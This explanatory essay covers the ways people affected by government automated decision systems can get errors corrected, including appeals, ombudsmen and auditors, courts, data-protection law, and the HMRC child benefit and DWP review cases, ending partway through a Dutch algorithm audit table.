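# How people affected by government AI can get it corrected: appeals, oversight bodies, community control and courts, and how to combine them

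## What it means to correct a government AI system

Governments use software to decide who receives a benefit, how many hours of care a disabled person gets, whose tax return to examine and where to send police. Some of these systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, but many apply rules that officials wrote. Either kind can be wrong about one person or about thousands. Most countries already have institutions that deal with official mistakes, such as tribunals, auditors, ombudsmen, local boards, courts and parliaments. Scholars and campaigners disagree about which of them should be mainly responsible for correcting mistakes that involve software, partly because each can correct only some kinds of fault.

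Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, lost her Child Benefit in 2025 because official records showed that she had moved to Spain, though she had never been there and had no passport. The Detail, a Belfast investigative news site, reported her case in *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. Pearson thought the letter about her supposed move was a scam and ignored it until the money failed to arrive. She then contacted HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, which reinstated her a week later.

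She was one of 23,794 people whose payments HMRC suspended in about three months. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes how the Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and flagged people who seemed to have left the country and not returned. Those details record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a British job, and dropped 12% of the matches because they found them. HMRC had only temporary staff for the wider rollout. It judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases had turned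 out to be eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

If contacting HMRC had failed, Pearson could have turned to the advice in the charity Working Families' *Response to Child Benefit payments stopped because of going on holiday* (2025), which told parents to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" within a month and, if HMRC did not change its decision, to appeal to an independent tribunal. HMRC has no fixed deadline for reconsidering, as Revenuebenefits' *Child Benefit and Guardian's Allowance* explains. The tribunal can replace a wrong decision, but according to Turn2us' *Challenging a Child Benefit or Guardian's Allowance decision* it cannot change the law or deal with complaints about delay and poor service. In their original text, *The Child Benefit and Guardian's Allowance (Decisions and Appeals) Regulations 2003* also list the suspension of a payment among the decisions that cannot be appealed.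 A parent could therefore appeal once HMRC had ended her entitlement, but not in the weeks before, when her money had stopped and the enquiry was still open.

Pearson is an affected person, meaning someone subject to a public system's decisions, whether or not she chose to use it. The term also covers people whose community is subject to those decisions, such as residents of a street under camera surveillance. A correction mechanism is a standing procedure or body that affected people can use to get a decision or the system behind it changed.

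### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes, recommends or steers an official decision. The travel match steered decisions by picking out which families, among the 6.9 million who receive the benefit, would come under suspicion, and HMRC stopped the money as soon as it opened an enquiry. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because its staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand. That is true on a narrow definition, but the wider one matters to somebody in Pearson's position.

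Canada's federal government uses a similar definition. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, and its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists rules-based systems alongside regression and predictive analytics. A narrower definition would let an agency exempt almost any system by having a clerk make the final decision. The clerk may well have human override, meaning the power to replace the system's result, but using it takes practical means as well as legal authority. HMRC's temporary staff could lawfully have left a payment running, but they didn't have the payroll check they needed to know when to do so.

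Much of the evidence on correction comes from systems that used no machine learning, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts with a fixed averaging formula. These cases are still good evidence about institutions, because how the software reached its result has very little effect on whether a claimant hears about a decision, whether anyone independent reviews it, and whether the agency complies with the ruling. They are weaker evidence where success depended on someone reading the rule. A lawyer can show that a written formula conflicts with the statute, but a model with thousands of learned weights has no written rule to compare with it, so a mechanism that worked against a formula may work less well against a model.

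### Four things that can be wrong

The simplest fault is a mistake about the facts of one case, such as the false finding that Pearson had moved to Spain. This is an individual error, meaning a wrong result in one person's case. An appeal suits it well because the affected person knows the truth, often has the evidence, and needs someone with authority to review the decision.

The data or the model may be at fault instead. The first rollout used only flight records, so families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked like emigrants. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible. No family could have seen that pattern from its own letter. This is a systemic error, a fault that produces wrong results in many cases. A tribunal can reinstate one family's payments, but the same data match can still wrongly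 flag others. Finding the pattern requires someone to count across cases, such as an auditor, the agency itself or an ombudsman (an independent public office that investigates complaints about administration and can usually recommend remedies but not order them). The full remedy is to re-decide all affected cases, including those of people who never complained. HMRC did part of this in autumn 2025, when it ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. By the end of April 2026, there had been around 300 mandatory reconsiderations, the formal route for challenging a decision.

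The next fault was in a rule, so even perfect data would not have fixed it. HMRC stopped payments before asking for evidence, and maintained that the legislation gave it discretion to do so. If such a rule breaks the law, a court can say so through judicial review, in which it decides whether a decision was lawful. (In merits review, which many tribunals carry out, the tribunal decides whether the decision was the right one and can replace it.) If the rule is lawful but harsh, the agency or the legislature has to change it. HMRC changed this rule itself, and since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

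Finally, people may object to the purpose of a system. Someone could accept that the match works and still think the state should not search families' travel records to police a children's allowance, and better accuracy would not answer that objection. HMRC had considered asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, but preferred the match because it bothered fewer people. That is a political judgement, which can be revisited through legislatures, community boards with a say over adoption, and an outright refusal to deploy. The auditors criticised how HMRC had run the scheme and urged it to keep trying new methods, but did not address that judgement.

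These faults overlap in practice. Between the pilot and the rollout, the Home Office went from searching twelve months of travel to searching five years, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. The longer period raised the risk of flagging parents for an absence that ended before their child was born. That fault could be called either bad data or a bad rule. When choosing a mechanism, it is more useful to know how many cases share the fault and who has the power to remove it.

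### A duty on the agency, or a right for the person

Which mechanisms a person can use depends on the documents that govern the system. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions to ask of any law, order or plan: whom does the system affect, what harm does anyone track, where can a person complain, and who has authority to correct the result? (The title borrows two Sanskrit words from the economist Amartya Sen: *niti* for rules and institutions, and *nyaya* for what they actually deliver to people.) A document that answers only the first two questions lets the state see the system's effects but doesn't show an affected person what she can do about them.

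HMRC would have scored badly on the question about harm. It tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but it did not directly measure what eligible claimants went through and could not tell the auditors how long it took, on average, to reinstate a payment.

The four questions depend on the difference between an agency duty and a right. An agency duty binds officials through their chain of command, and if they neglect it, their superiors may or may not act. A right belongs to the affected person, who can invoke it herself. Notice, which means telling a person about a decision, the automated system's part in it and how to challenge it, can be either. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework requires state agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but it disclaims any right that a person could enforce against the state, so someone who is not notified cannot use the framework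 to demand notice.

Gaikwad and colleagues found this pattern across North Carolina's rules for its own systems. They spoke to nine people who sat on the state's AI advisory council, some before the council published an AI roadmap in July 2026 and some after, and read 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. Duties to keep inventories of AI systems and set up oversight teams were in force, but in those documents they found no measure in force that gives a person an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision by the state. Of the six North Carolina instruments they scored against the four questions, the only one in force that lets a person go to court is a 2024 law on sexual and altered private images, which targets the individuals who make and share them. The roadmap recommends a public feedback channel by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits by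 March 2027, but it is advisory. Part of the reason is that a governor can order an inventory alone, whereas a right to sue needs the legislature.

This finding has limits. North Carolina's benefit claimants can still appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, although a claimant who does not know that software was used has little reason to question it there. The study uses a single report for each of the other 18 states, so it can't be used to judge how common the pattern is, and the researchers spoke to council members, not residents. An unenforceable duty can also still be useful because, as Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge, an agency may simply comply.

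A duty on an agency may not protect people if the agency does not comply or a new government withdraws the duty. A 2024 United States federal memorandum required agencies to give notice and an opt-out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both, though it kept appeals and human oversight. Canada's notice requirement is also a duty on departments, and the executive can amend the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which imposes it. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions falls between such a duty and a right that people can enforce themselves, because it gives consumers notice, correction and human review but only the attorney general can enforce it.

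Rights are also limited by which decisions they cover. In the child benefit case, British parents had a statutory right of appeal, but it did not apply to the suspension of their benefit, which was the decision that hurt them.

### The families of mechanism

The table sets out five families of mechanism as they usually work. Powers vary a good deal from one country to another.

| Family | Who can start it | What it can change | How fast | Does the result bind? |
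|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The affected person | The decision in her own case | Weeks to months, sometimes longer | Yes, for that case, once a tribunal decides |
| Oversight body (auditor, ombudsman, regulator) | Often anyone with a complaint; many bodies can also start on their own initiative | Data, model and procedure across many cases | Months | Usually not; some regulators can give orders |
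| Community board | Residents, board members or the agency, depending on its founding rules | Conditions of use, sometimes adoption itself | Weeks to months, ideally before use | Depends on its founding rules; many boards only advise |
| Court or legislature | For a court, a person or group with legal standing; for a legislature, its members | The rule; a legislature can also change the purpose | Often years | Yes |
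| Refusal to deploy | The agency, its minister or an elected body | The purpose, since the system never runs | At once, if it comes before launch | Until somebody with the same power reverses it |

Faster forms of recourse tend to be less durable. Gaikwad and colleagues describe recourse based on administrative policy as fast but revocable, and recourse based on statute as durable but slow. Even statutory duties can be delayed. The European Union wrote recourse duties into legislation, then postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027.

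A body's formal power is also a poor guide to whether it will catch a given fault. A review board, a standing panel that examines a system before or during its use, had looked at HMRC's scheme and recommended the wider rollout. Its remit covered the sharing of data between departments but not what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell it about moving the payroll check. HMRC's own complaint figures, which covered Child Benefit as a whole, showed no rise. Claimants who telephoned, members of Parliament and the press raised the alarm. None of them could order HMRC to do anything, but it began changing the process within two to four weeks. The National Audit Office, which can only make recommendations, published its findings in June 2026, some eight months after the trouble surfaced, and Marks undertook to implement every recommendation. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group told The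 Detail that Britain's data protection regulator could have ordered the government to stop, and asked why it had opened no formal investigation.

How many of these safeguards a system needs depends on its stakes, meaning how serious its errors would be, how long they would last, whether anyone could undo them, and how many people they would affect. Seriousness depends on the person's circumstances as well as the sum. Child Benefit pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one, which a well-paid couple might not miss for a month but a single parent would miss at once. HMRC could backdate the money but could not undo the weeks people had spent without it, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people. The same faulty process reached thousands of eligible households within a few months. Some governments turn these factors into a stakes level,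 a formal grade that determines which safeguards a system must have. The grade's accuracy depends on the forecast behind it, and before the rollout HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden".

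## The case for individual appeals

Supporters of individual appeals argue that people usually know the facts of their own lives better than a government agency does, so they are well placed to spot mistakes about them. Tina Pearson, for example, knew that she had never been to Spain, but HMRC did not. Supporters also argue that the state owes people reasons when it takes something away from them, and that people who are right should win without first having to interest a politician or a journalist. An appeal lets them do so, because it is a request that someone with authority reverse a decision about them or make it again. American lawyers call the underlying principle due process.

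The U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case that involved no software. New York City residents had sued because officials had stopped their aid, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then introduced a procedure for cases where a caseworker and a supervisor both thought someone was no longer eligible. It sent the recipient its reasons in writing and gave her seven days to request a review by a more senior official. She could send that official a written statement but could not speak to him. If he agreed with the caseworker, her aid stopped at once, and she could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after that.

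The Court held that this hearing came too late. People who qualified for welfare had a statutory entitlement to it, so the state could not treat it as a favour. Before stopping payments, officials had to tell the recipient why, let her answer in person and question the witnesses against her, and let her bring a lawyer if she could find one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. He should also state his reasons and the evidence he relied on. A written statement from the recipient was not enough, because most recipients could not write effectively or get professional help.

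Those protections work best when a person made the decision and can explain it. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation had made them much less valuable. Her examples were mostly American benefit systems that ran on coded rules, and she found that programmers often changed a rule while translating it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for instance, applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in breach of federal and state law. A patient could have been refused under those limits even if every fact in her file was correct.

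When Kaminski and Urban published *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), American proposals for regulating AI relied largely on checks before a system went live and on governing systems as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argued for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This view is compatible with audits and oversight, but holds that they cannot replace a claim that affected people can bring themselves.

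### What each step of an appeal needs

An appeal can fail at several points, and a failure at one can make the others useless. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts these failures into five types: the person does not know why she lost (opacity), she gets an explanation she cannot check, she has evidence but no forum to take it to, the forum has no standard for success, or she can meet the standard but get no remedy.

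An appeal begins with notice. Citron described systems in California and Texas that ended people's benefits without warning, and parents who were never told that a federal database had wrongly listed them as owing child support. People also need to know when software was involved. Someone who doesn't know that a data match started the enquiry may spend her appeal arguing with the wrong official about the wrong thing. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an American workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, recommended that agencies also tell the public before adopting a system, so that people can challenge the design before it harms anyone.

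The notice also has to give reasons she can answer. An agency can supply them only if its software keeps an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules it applied to reach each result. Citron found that the Colorado and Texas benefits systems kept none. Colorado's software also prompted caseworkers to ask whether homeless people applying for food stamps were "beggars", which no federal or state policy required. An applicant who was denied food stamps after being asked this could not tell whether a caseworker had recorded a fact wrongly or a programmer had invented a rule. She would need different arguments, and perhaps a different forum, to challenge each error.

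She then needs the evidence. In *Goldberg* this meant the case file and the witnesses, but if software contributed to the decision, she also needs the data it used and some way to examine how it used them. Contractors may call the method a trade secret. The agency may also have updated the software since the decision, which is why Landau and colleagues wanted agencies to keep old versions and be able to reproduce any challenged decision. When Eric Loomis contested his sentence in Wisconsin, he could not find out how COMPAS, a commercial program that had scored his risk of reoffending, weighted its inputs. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the program's use.

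Stewart tried to measure how much evidence matters, using 168 legal challenges to automated decisions in several countries, many of them against private employers, lenders and landlords. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they got at least partial evidence, and in one of the 11 where they got none. It is hard to infer cause from these figures, as Stewart accepts, because lawyers tend not to file cases they cannot prove. One person did all the coding, and another table in the paper has 13 resolved cases without evidence rather than 11. In doubtful cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway. In the one success without evidence, California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry and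 pressure from legislators. Supporters of appeals do not want people to have to rely on that kind of rescue.

With her evidence in hand, the person needs a reviewer who can replace the result and is willing to. Citron worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence. The usual rules on impartiality do not catch it, because they look for a personal or financial connection to the parties, and a replacement hearing officer would probably have the same bias. She proposed training hearing officers to expect errors and making them explain in detail why they relied on the software. (How many people appeal, and how reviewers behave when they do, is a matter for a later section.)

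Even a sceptical reviewer may need an expert to examine the software, and an agency will object that this costs far more than one person's food stamps are worth. American courts weigh such costs and benefits under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and Citron expected them to side with the agency. She thought this calculation was wrong, because a court that looks at one hearing counts the whole cost of the expert and almost none of the benefit. If a $20,000 expert in a hearing over a $2,000 claim exposes a fault that would have affected 5,000 claimants, the expert has cost $4 for each of them. The argument depends on the agency fixing the code afterwards.

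The reviewer also needs a standard for judging whether the decision was right. Checking that the software worked as designed isn't enough, because some tools get a share of cases wrong even when they work perfectly. *Challenging the Machine*, an article by the workshop's organisers on the legal news site Lawfare, argues that if the law grants a disability benefit on grounds of "medical necessity", the reviewer should ask whether the care is necessary, and the applicant should be free to rely on facts that the software never considered. Otherwise the software's list of factors in effect replaces the statute.

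Finally, a successful appeal has to lead to a correction. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. A government agency can do the same if it restores a payment but does not correct the entry that triggered the suspension, since the next data match may flag the same person again. One person's successful appeal also does nothing for others with the same problem unless the agency acts on it. Citron did not expect hearings alone to deal with that. She also wanted agencies to publish their source code, test it on scenarios written by independent policy experts, and set up boards through which the public could comment on a system's design.

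### Why an explanation does not settle the matter

Much technical work has gone into making software explain its results, on the assumption that people can then challenge them. Two papers from 2026 show why that assumption often fails. Both are mainly about machine learning, and their examples come mostly from lending, hiring and education.

Suppose an agency refuses a woman a hardship grant and tells her that she would have got it with £500 less in savings. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. She may reasonably think that £500 should not matter so much. Even if she is right, the explanation does not establish that her own refusal was wrong, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. If two nearly identical people ought to get the same answer and the model gives them different ones, at least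 one answer is wrong, but it may be the other person's, because perhaps neither should get the grant. The paper reaches similar results for two other common methods: LIME, which estimates how each factor pushed the score up or down, and Anchors, which looks for the factors that were enough to determine the result. Most models make errors somewhere, and at best these explanations reveal that there is one near her case.

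Freiesleben and colleagues then asked what evidence would be strong enough to overturn a decision. They imagined a decision-maker who acts when the estimated probability of some hidden fact, such as a student having cheated, passes a chosen threshold. A person could challenge the decision on three grounds. First, the recorded details about her may be false, in which case she can prove the true ones and have the model run again. Second, the details may be right but leave out something important, such as the early drafts of a student accused of cheating. Third, the model may estimate the probability badly. To test for that, the agency could train 100 models on the same data, all about equally accurate. If 70 would refuse her and 30 would accept her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. This doesn't prove that the agency's own model is wrong, but unless the agency has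 a good reason to prefer that model, it has little ground for confidence in the refusal.

In Pearson's case, the move to Spain was false. For many other parents, the flight record may have been accurate, and the missing detail was a British payslip. With an explanation of the matching rule, these parents would have known what to send in, but the payslip itself would have won the appeal.

Huang and Grote (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They point out that many counterfactuals are true of any one decision and that the organisation chooses which to disclose. It might tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have got her the job, but not that being white would have too. Checking properly for discrimination also means testing combinations of characteristics, because a model might favour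 white men without favouring all white people or all men. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

Huang and Grote are nevertheless more hopeful about explanations than Freiesleben and colleagues, mostly because they apply a lower standard. They ask whether the information is enough to make someone review the decision, and a counterfactual showing that race alone would have changed the result clearly meets that standard. Together, the papers suggest that an explanation may be enough to open an appeal but will seldom be enough to win it.

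Their remedy is to let people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. Under a similar but more detailed proposal by Stewart, a person could run up to 50 altered versions of her case through the same version of the software within 30 days of a decision. If a 58-year-old job applicant found that a later graduation year raised her score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60, the employer would have to justify the difference. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow the tests only through licensed representatives or similar intermediaries, and this restriction would apply to a scheme like HMRC's. These are still only proposals. Too many queries could expose private data or let someone copy the model, and an organisation could program its software to behave better when it detects a test. Many ordinary mistakes also don't need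 such tests. Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. The bank could show her the record and ask if it was correct.

### What European and British law provides

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. A public body or company may not take a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has consented. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it usually would for a government system, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore leaves much to each country's legislature,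 and Kaminski and Urban observed that the regulation barely spells out the right to contest. Article 22 also does not guarantee an independent reviewer, because it provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that an automated credit score is itself a "decision" if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid the article by having one body produce the score and another send the refusal. The regulation also binds public authorities, many of which act on scores that someone else has calculated. As Stewart notes, the Court did not consider whether people may test the system.

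In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The EU Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to describe the method it had actually used, so that she could understand which of her personal data had gone into the result. It did not have to hand over the algorithm. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on each side, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains.

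This ruling addresses opacity and partly addresses the problem of evidence, since someone who knows which data the agency used can check whether the data are correct. It does not let them run the system on corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR, read broadly, already gives people that access, but the Court has not held this.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes the changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Shoosmiths expected to take effect early in 2026. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, a public body can rely on software alone whenever it has an ordinary legal basis, such as carrying out a task in the public interest. The affected person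 still has the right to human intervention, to give her views and to contest the result. Britain therefore relies more on people challenging automated decisions after they are made.

Those rights apply only where no human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, and ministers can decide whether particular activities count as meaningful involvement. If HMRC was right that it had used no automated decision-making on Child Benefit, parents had no right to contest under these rules. A parent could argue that the staff's involvement had not been meaningful, but she would have to win that argument before anyone looked at whether she lived in Britain. A separate right lets people object to any use of their data for a public task, and the authority must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths points out that answering such an objection requires some human review,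 though perhaps only of the practice in general and not of the person's own case.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

Whether a decision takes effect during an appeal depends on the programme's rules. In New York before *Goldberg*, a welfare recipient who won her hearing got back everything the city had wrongly withheld. The Supreme Court thought repayment was not enough, because someone without savings cannot buy food with money she may receive months later. She also has to spend her days finding money for food and rent, which leaves her less able to fight her case. If an agency stops payment before the hearing, the people it harms most are therefore also the least likely to get the mistake corrected. The Court distinguished welfare recipients from dismissed government employees and taxpayers refused an exemption, who would usually have something else to live on, and it accepted that the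 state may end some other benefits before a hearing.

Paying people while they appeal costs money, and the Court admitted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to those who lost. It thought prompt hearings could limit the expense. In a dissent quoted in Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)*, Justice Hugo Black objected that the Constitution did not require the government to keep paying people its own officials believed were ineligible.

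The strength of Black's objection depends partly on how often the officials are right. In the child benefit case, most of the families whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible. At the rate for one child, four more weeks of payments to the ineligible families would have cost roughly £1 million, while stopping payments first withheld about £1.6 million from eligible families over the same period. If the match had been right 95% of the time, HMRC would have saved more than it withheld from eligible families, though a lost pound still matters more to a single parent than to the Treasury.

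HMRC now asks for proof before it suspends a payment, which meets part of the *Goldberg* standard by giving people a warning and a chance to respond. But HMRC itself still judges the response. The practice also depends on people answering the letter, and Pearson had thought hers was a scam.

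## The case for independent oversight bodies

People appeal when they have received a decision and have reason to doubt it. Supporters of independent oversight think appeals never reveal most faults in automated systems, because these faults can't be seen in a single case. They conclude that someone with access to the whole system has to look for them, whether or not anybody has complained.

Suppose a model picks 10% of claimants over 45 for a check and only 5% of younger claimants, although both groups make mistakes equally often. Half of the older claimants it picks would not have been picked if the model had used the younger group's rate. None of them can tell which half they are in, and a claimant's own file may even contain a sensible reason for a check. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the two groups, which requires everybody's records.

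### Selection without a decision

Tools that only choose whom to investigate are especially hard to challenge. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to select claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP said the model would only help select cases and staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

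The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, are older than the model. They check whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP has planned about 8 million of them. Their budget rose from £28 million in 2022–23 to £286 million in 2024–25, according to *DWP's targeted case review*, from the charity Child Poverty Action Group.

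Someone whose benefit is cut after a review can appeal against the cut, but the tribunal would consider how much she was entitled to, not why DWP had picked her for review. If the review finds nothing wrong, she has no decision to appeal, even though she has spent weeks collecting documents.

Repeated selection can do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes "Jane", a 64-year-old in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 led her to attempt suicide, and DWP knew this. DWP started another review less than three months after the first ended, though it is supposed to wait at least six months. It apologised, resumed that review in March 2026, and opened another in November. There is no evidence that a model selected her. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP has failed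 to resolve, recommended £100 and an apology because DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. DWP told her the same day that she would face no more reviews. The examiner's finding did not explain why DWP kept choosing her, although she had asked.

Her experience is one case, and research on the reviews is at an early stage. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of them. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants and raises significant doubts about whether the process can stay fair, but 22 people are too few to show whether the selection favours some groups over others.

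In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics, such as age and disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may well be accurate, since a review is not itself a fraud investigation, but the minister gave no rates, so the question about discrimination remained unanswered.

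The case for independent oversight still holds when staff make the decisions. A caseworker can judge whether the claim in front of her is correct, but she cannot tell from it whether the model should have chosen someone else. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that there is little evidence that human overseers reliably protect people. It proposes requiring agencies to prove that such oversight works, as part of a review by institutions before they adopt an algorithm.

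### Waiting for complaints, or inspecting

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the standard account of this choice, distinguishes two ways the US Congress can oversee agencies, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself reads an agency's documents, commissions studies and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency, such as access to information and the right to sue, and steps in when they complain.

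*The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, lays out the reasoning for "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress relies on complaints from outside to learn about problems in agencies. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they want credit for solving problems that voters care about. Fire alarms alert them to those problems and leave most of the work of monitoring to others. Legislators will therefore prefer alarms to inspections, and a Congress that rarely inspects its agencies may still have them well under control.

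The argument assumes that somebody notices the problem. In the child benefit case, people noticed because their money stopped. Someone who receives a review letter has no such sign that the selection is faulty.

It also matters who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare people who deal with an agency to students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when he marks them too high. Similarly, a claimant does not complain about the lack of a review that would have shown she was underpaid. Cameron and Gordon also warn that people with strong interests may sound the alarm so often that the authorities stop listening. In their study of elections, they found that an alarm works only if its audience can easily check it.

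That last condition is hard to meet when the agency holds all the evidence. In 2021 the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating a DWP algorithm that they suspected of unfairly targeting disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that after three years they had learned that the algorithm gave claimants a risk score, but that caseworkers never saw it and received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. To the best of Foxglove's knowledge, the algorithm was not causing the harm they had feared. An inspector with a right to see the system could probably have found this out much sooner, which would have helped the DWP as well as claimants.

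Inspection is expensive, though, and McCubbins and Schwartz were right that no legislature can inspect everything. Supporters of oversight can accept this and still argue that some systems will never prompt a complaint, so inspectors should look at those first.

### What the bodies can do

Several kinds of body already inspect government. The table shows their usual powers, which vary between countries.

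| Body | Access to code and data | Can it open an inquiry itself? | Can it give orders? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Files and testimony; few have staff who can read code | Many can; some need a complaint first | Usually only recommends | Can report a refusal to parliament |
| Public audit office | Wide access to an agency's records and systems | Yes | Only recommends | Often tracks its recommendations; parliament may question officials |
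| Data protection authority | Can demand personal data and inspect equipment | Yes | Yes; in the EU and Britain it can stop the use of data | Can enforce its orders |
| Equality body | Varies; usually widest in a formal investigation | Often, if it suspects discrimination | Varies; many recommend or support court cases | Varies |
| Inspector general (US federal) | The agency's records, with subpoenas for contractors | Yes | Only recommends | Reports outstanding recommendations to Congress |

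In an own-initiative investigation, an oversight body acts without waiting for a complaint, so it can examine a selection tool even when the people targeted know nothing about the tool. It can also produce figures that no appellant could, as the US health department's inspector general did by counting appeals against private Medicare plans.

An oversight body's power to give orders is less useful if it doesn't extend to the decisions people need corrected. In October 2026, Britain's Information Commission ordered the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to release a report on the quality of disability benefit assessments by telephone (Disability News Service, *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report*, 2026). The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a regulator can compel a department to disclose what it would rather keep private. Such an order gets people the document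 but does not correct anyone's assessment.

A body's remit also shapes what it looks for. Public auditors mostly ask whether a department spends money well. In *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examined six examples of new methods at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It found valuable experiments and urged DWP to build a culture where staff feel confident trying new things within clear boundaries. That is reasonable advice on productivity, but a worried claimant would first ask whether DWP selects people fairly.

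### An audit of nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an audit office despite its name, has done some of the most systematic work on auditing government algorithms. When it began, the government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Court developed one with the help of many public organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The requirements cover fixed rules as well as machine learning. The full Dutch report of the audit that followed, published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, groups the results under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

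For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms then in use. It looked for a large impact on citizens and businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a range of types and policy areas. Three of the nine met all the audit's requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
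| Judicial collection agency | Match traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Check that benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Check whether a foreign national has already registered | Failed on several counts; no agreement with the contractor on who was responsible for what |
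| Identity data office | Judge the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts; could not verify the contractor's algorithm |
| Enterprise agency | Decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Failed; weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Award housing benefit | Failed; weak IT controls |
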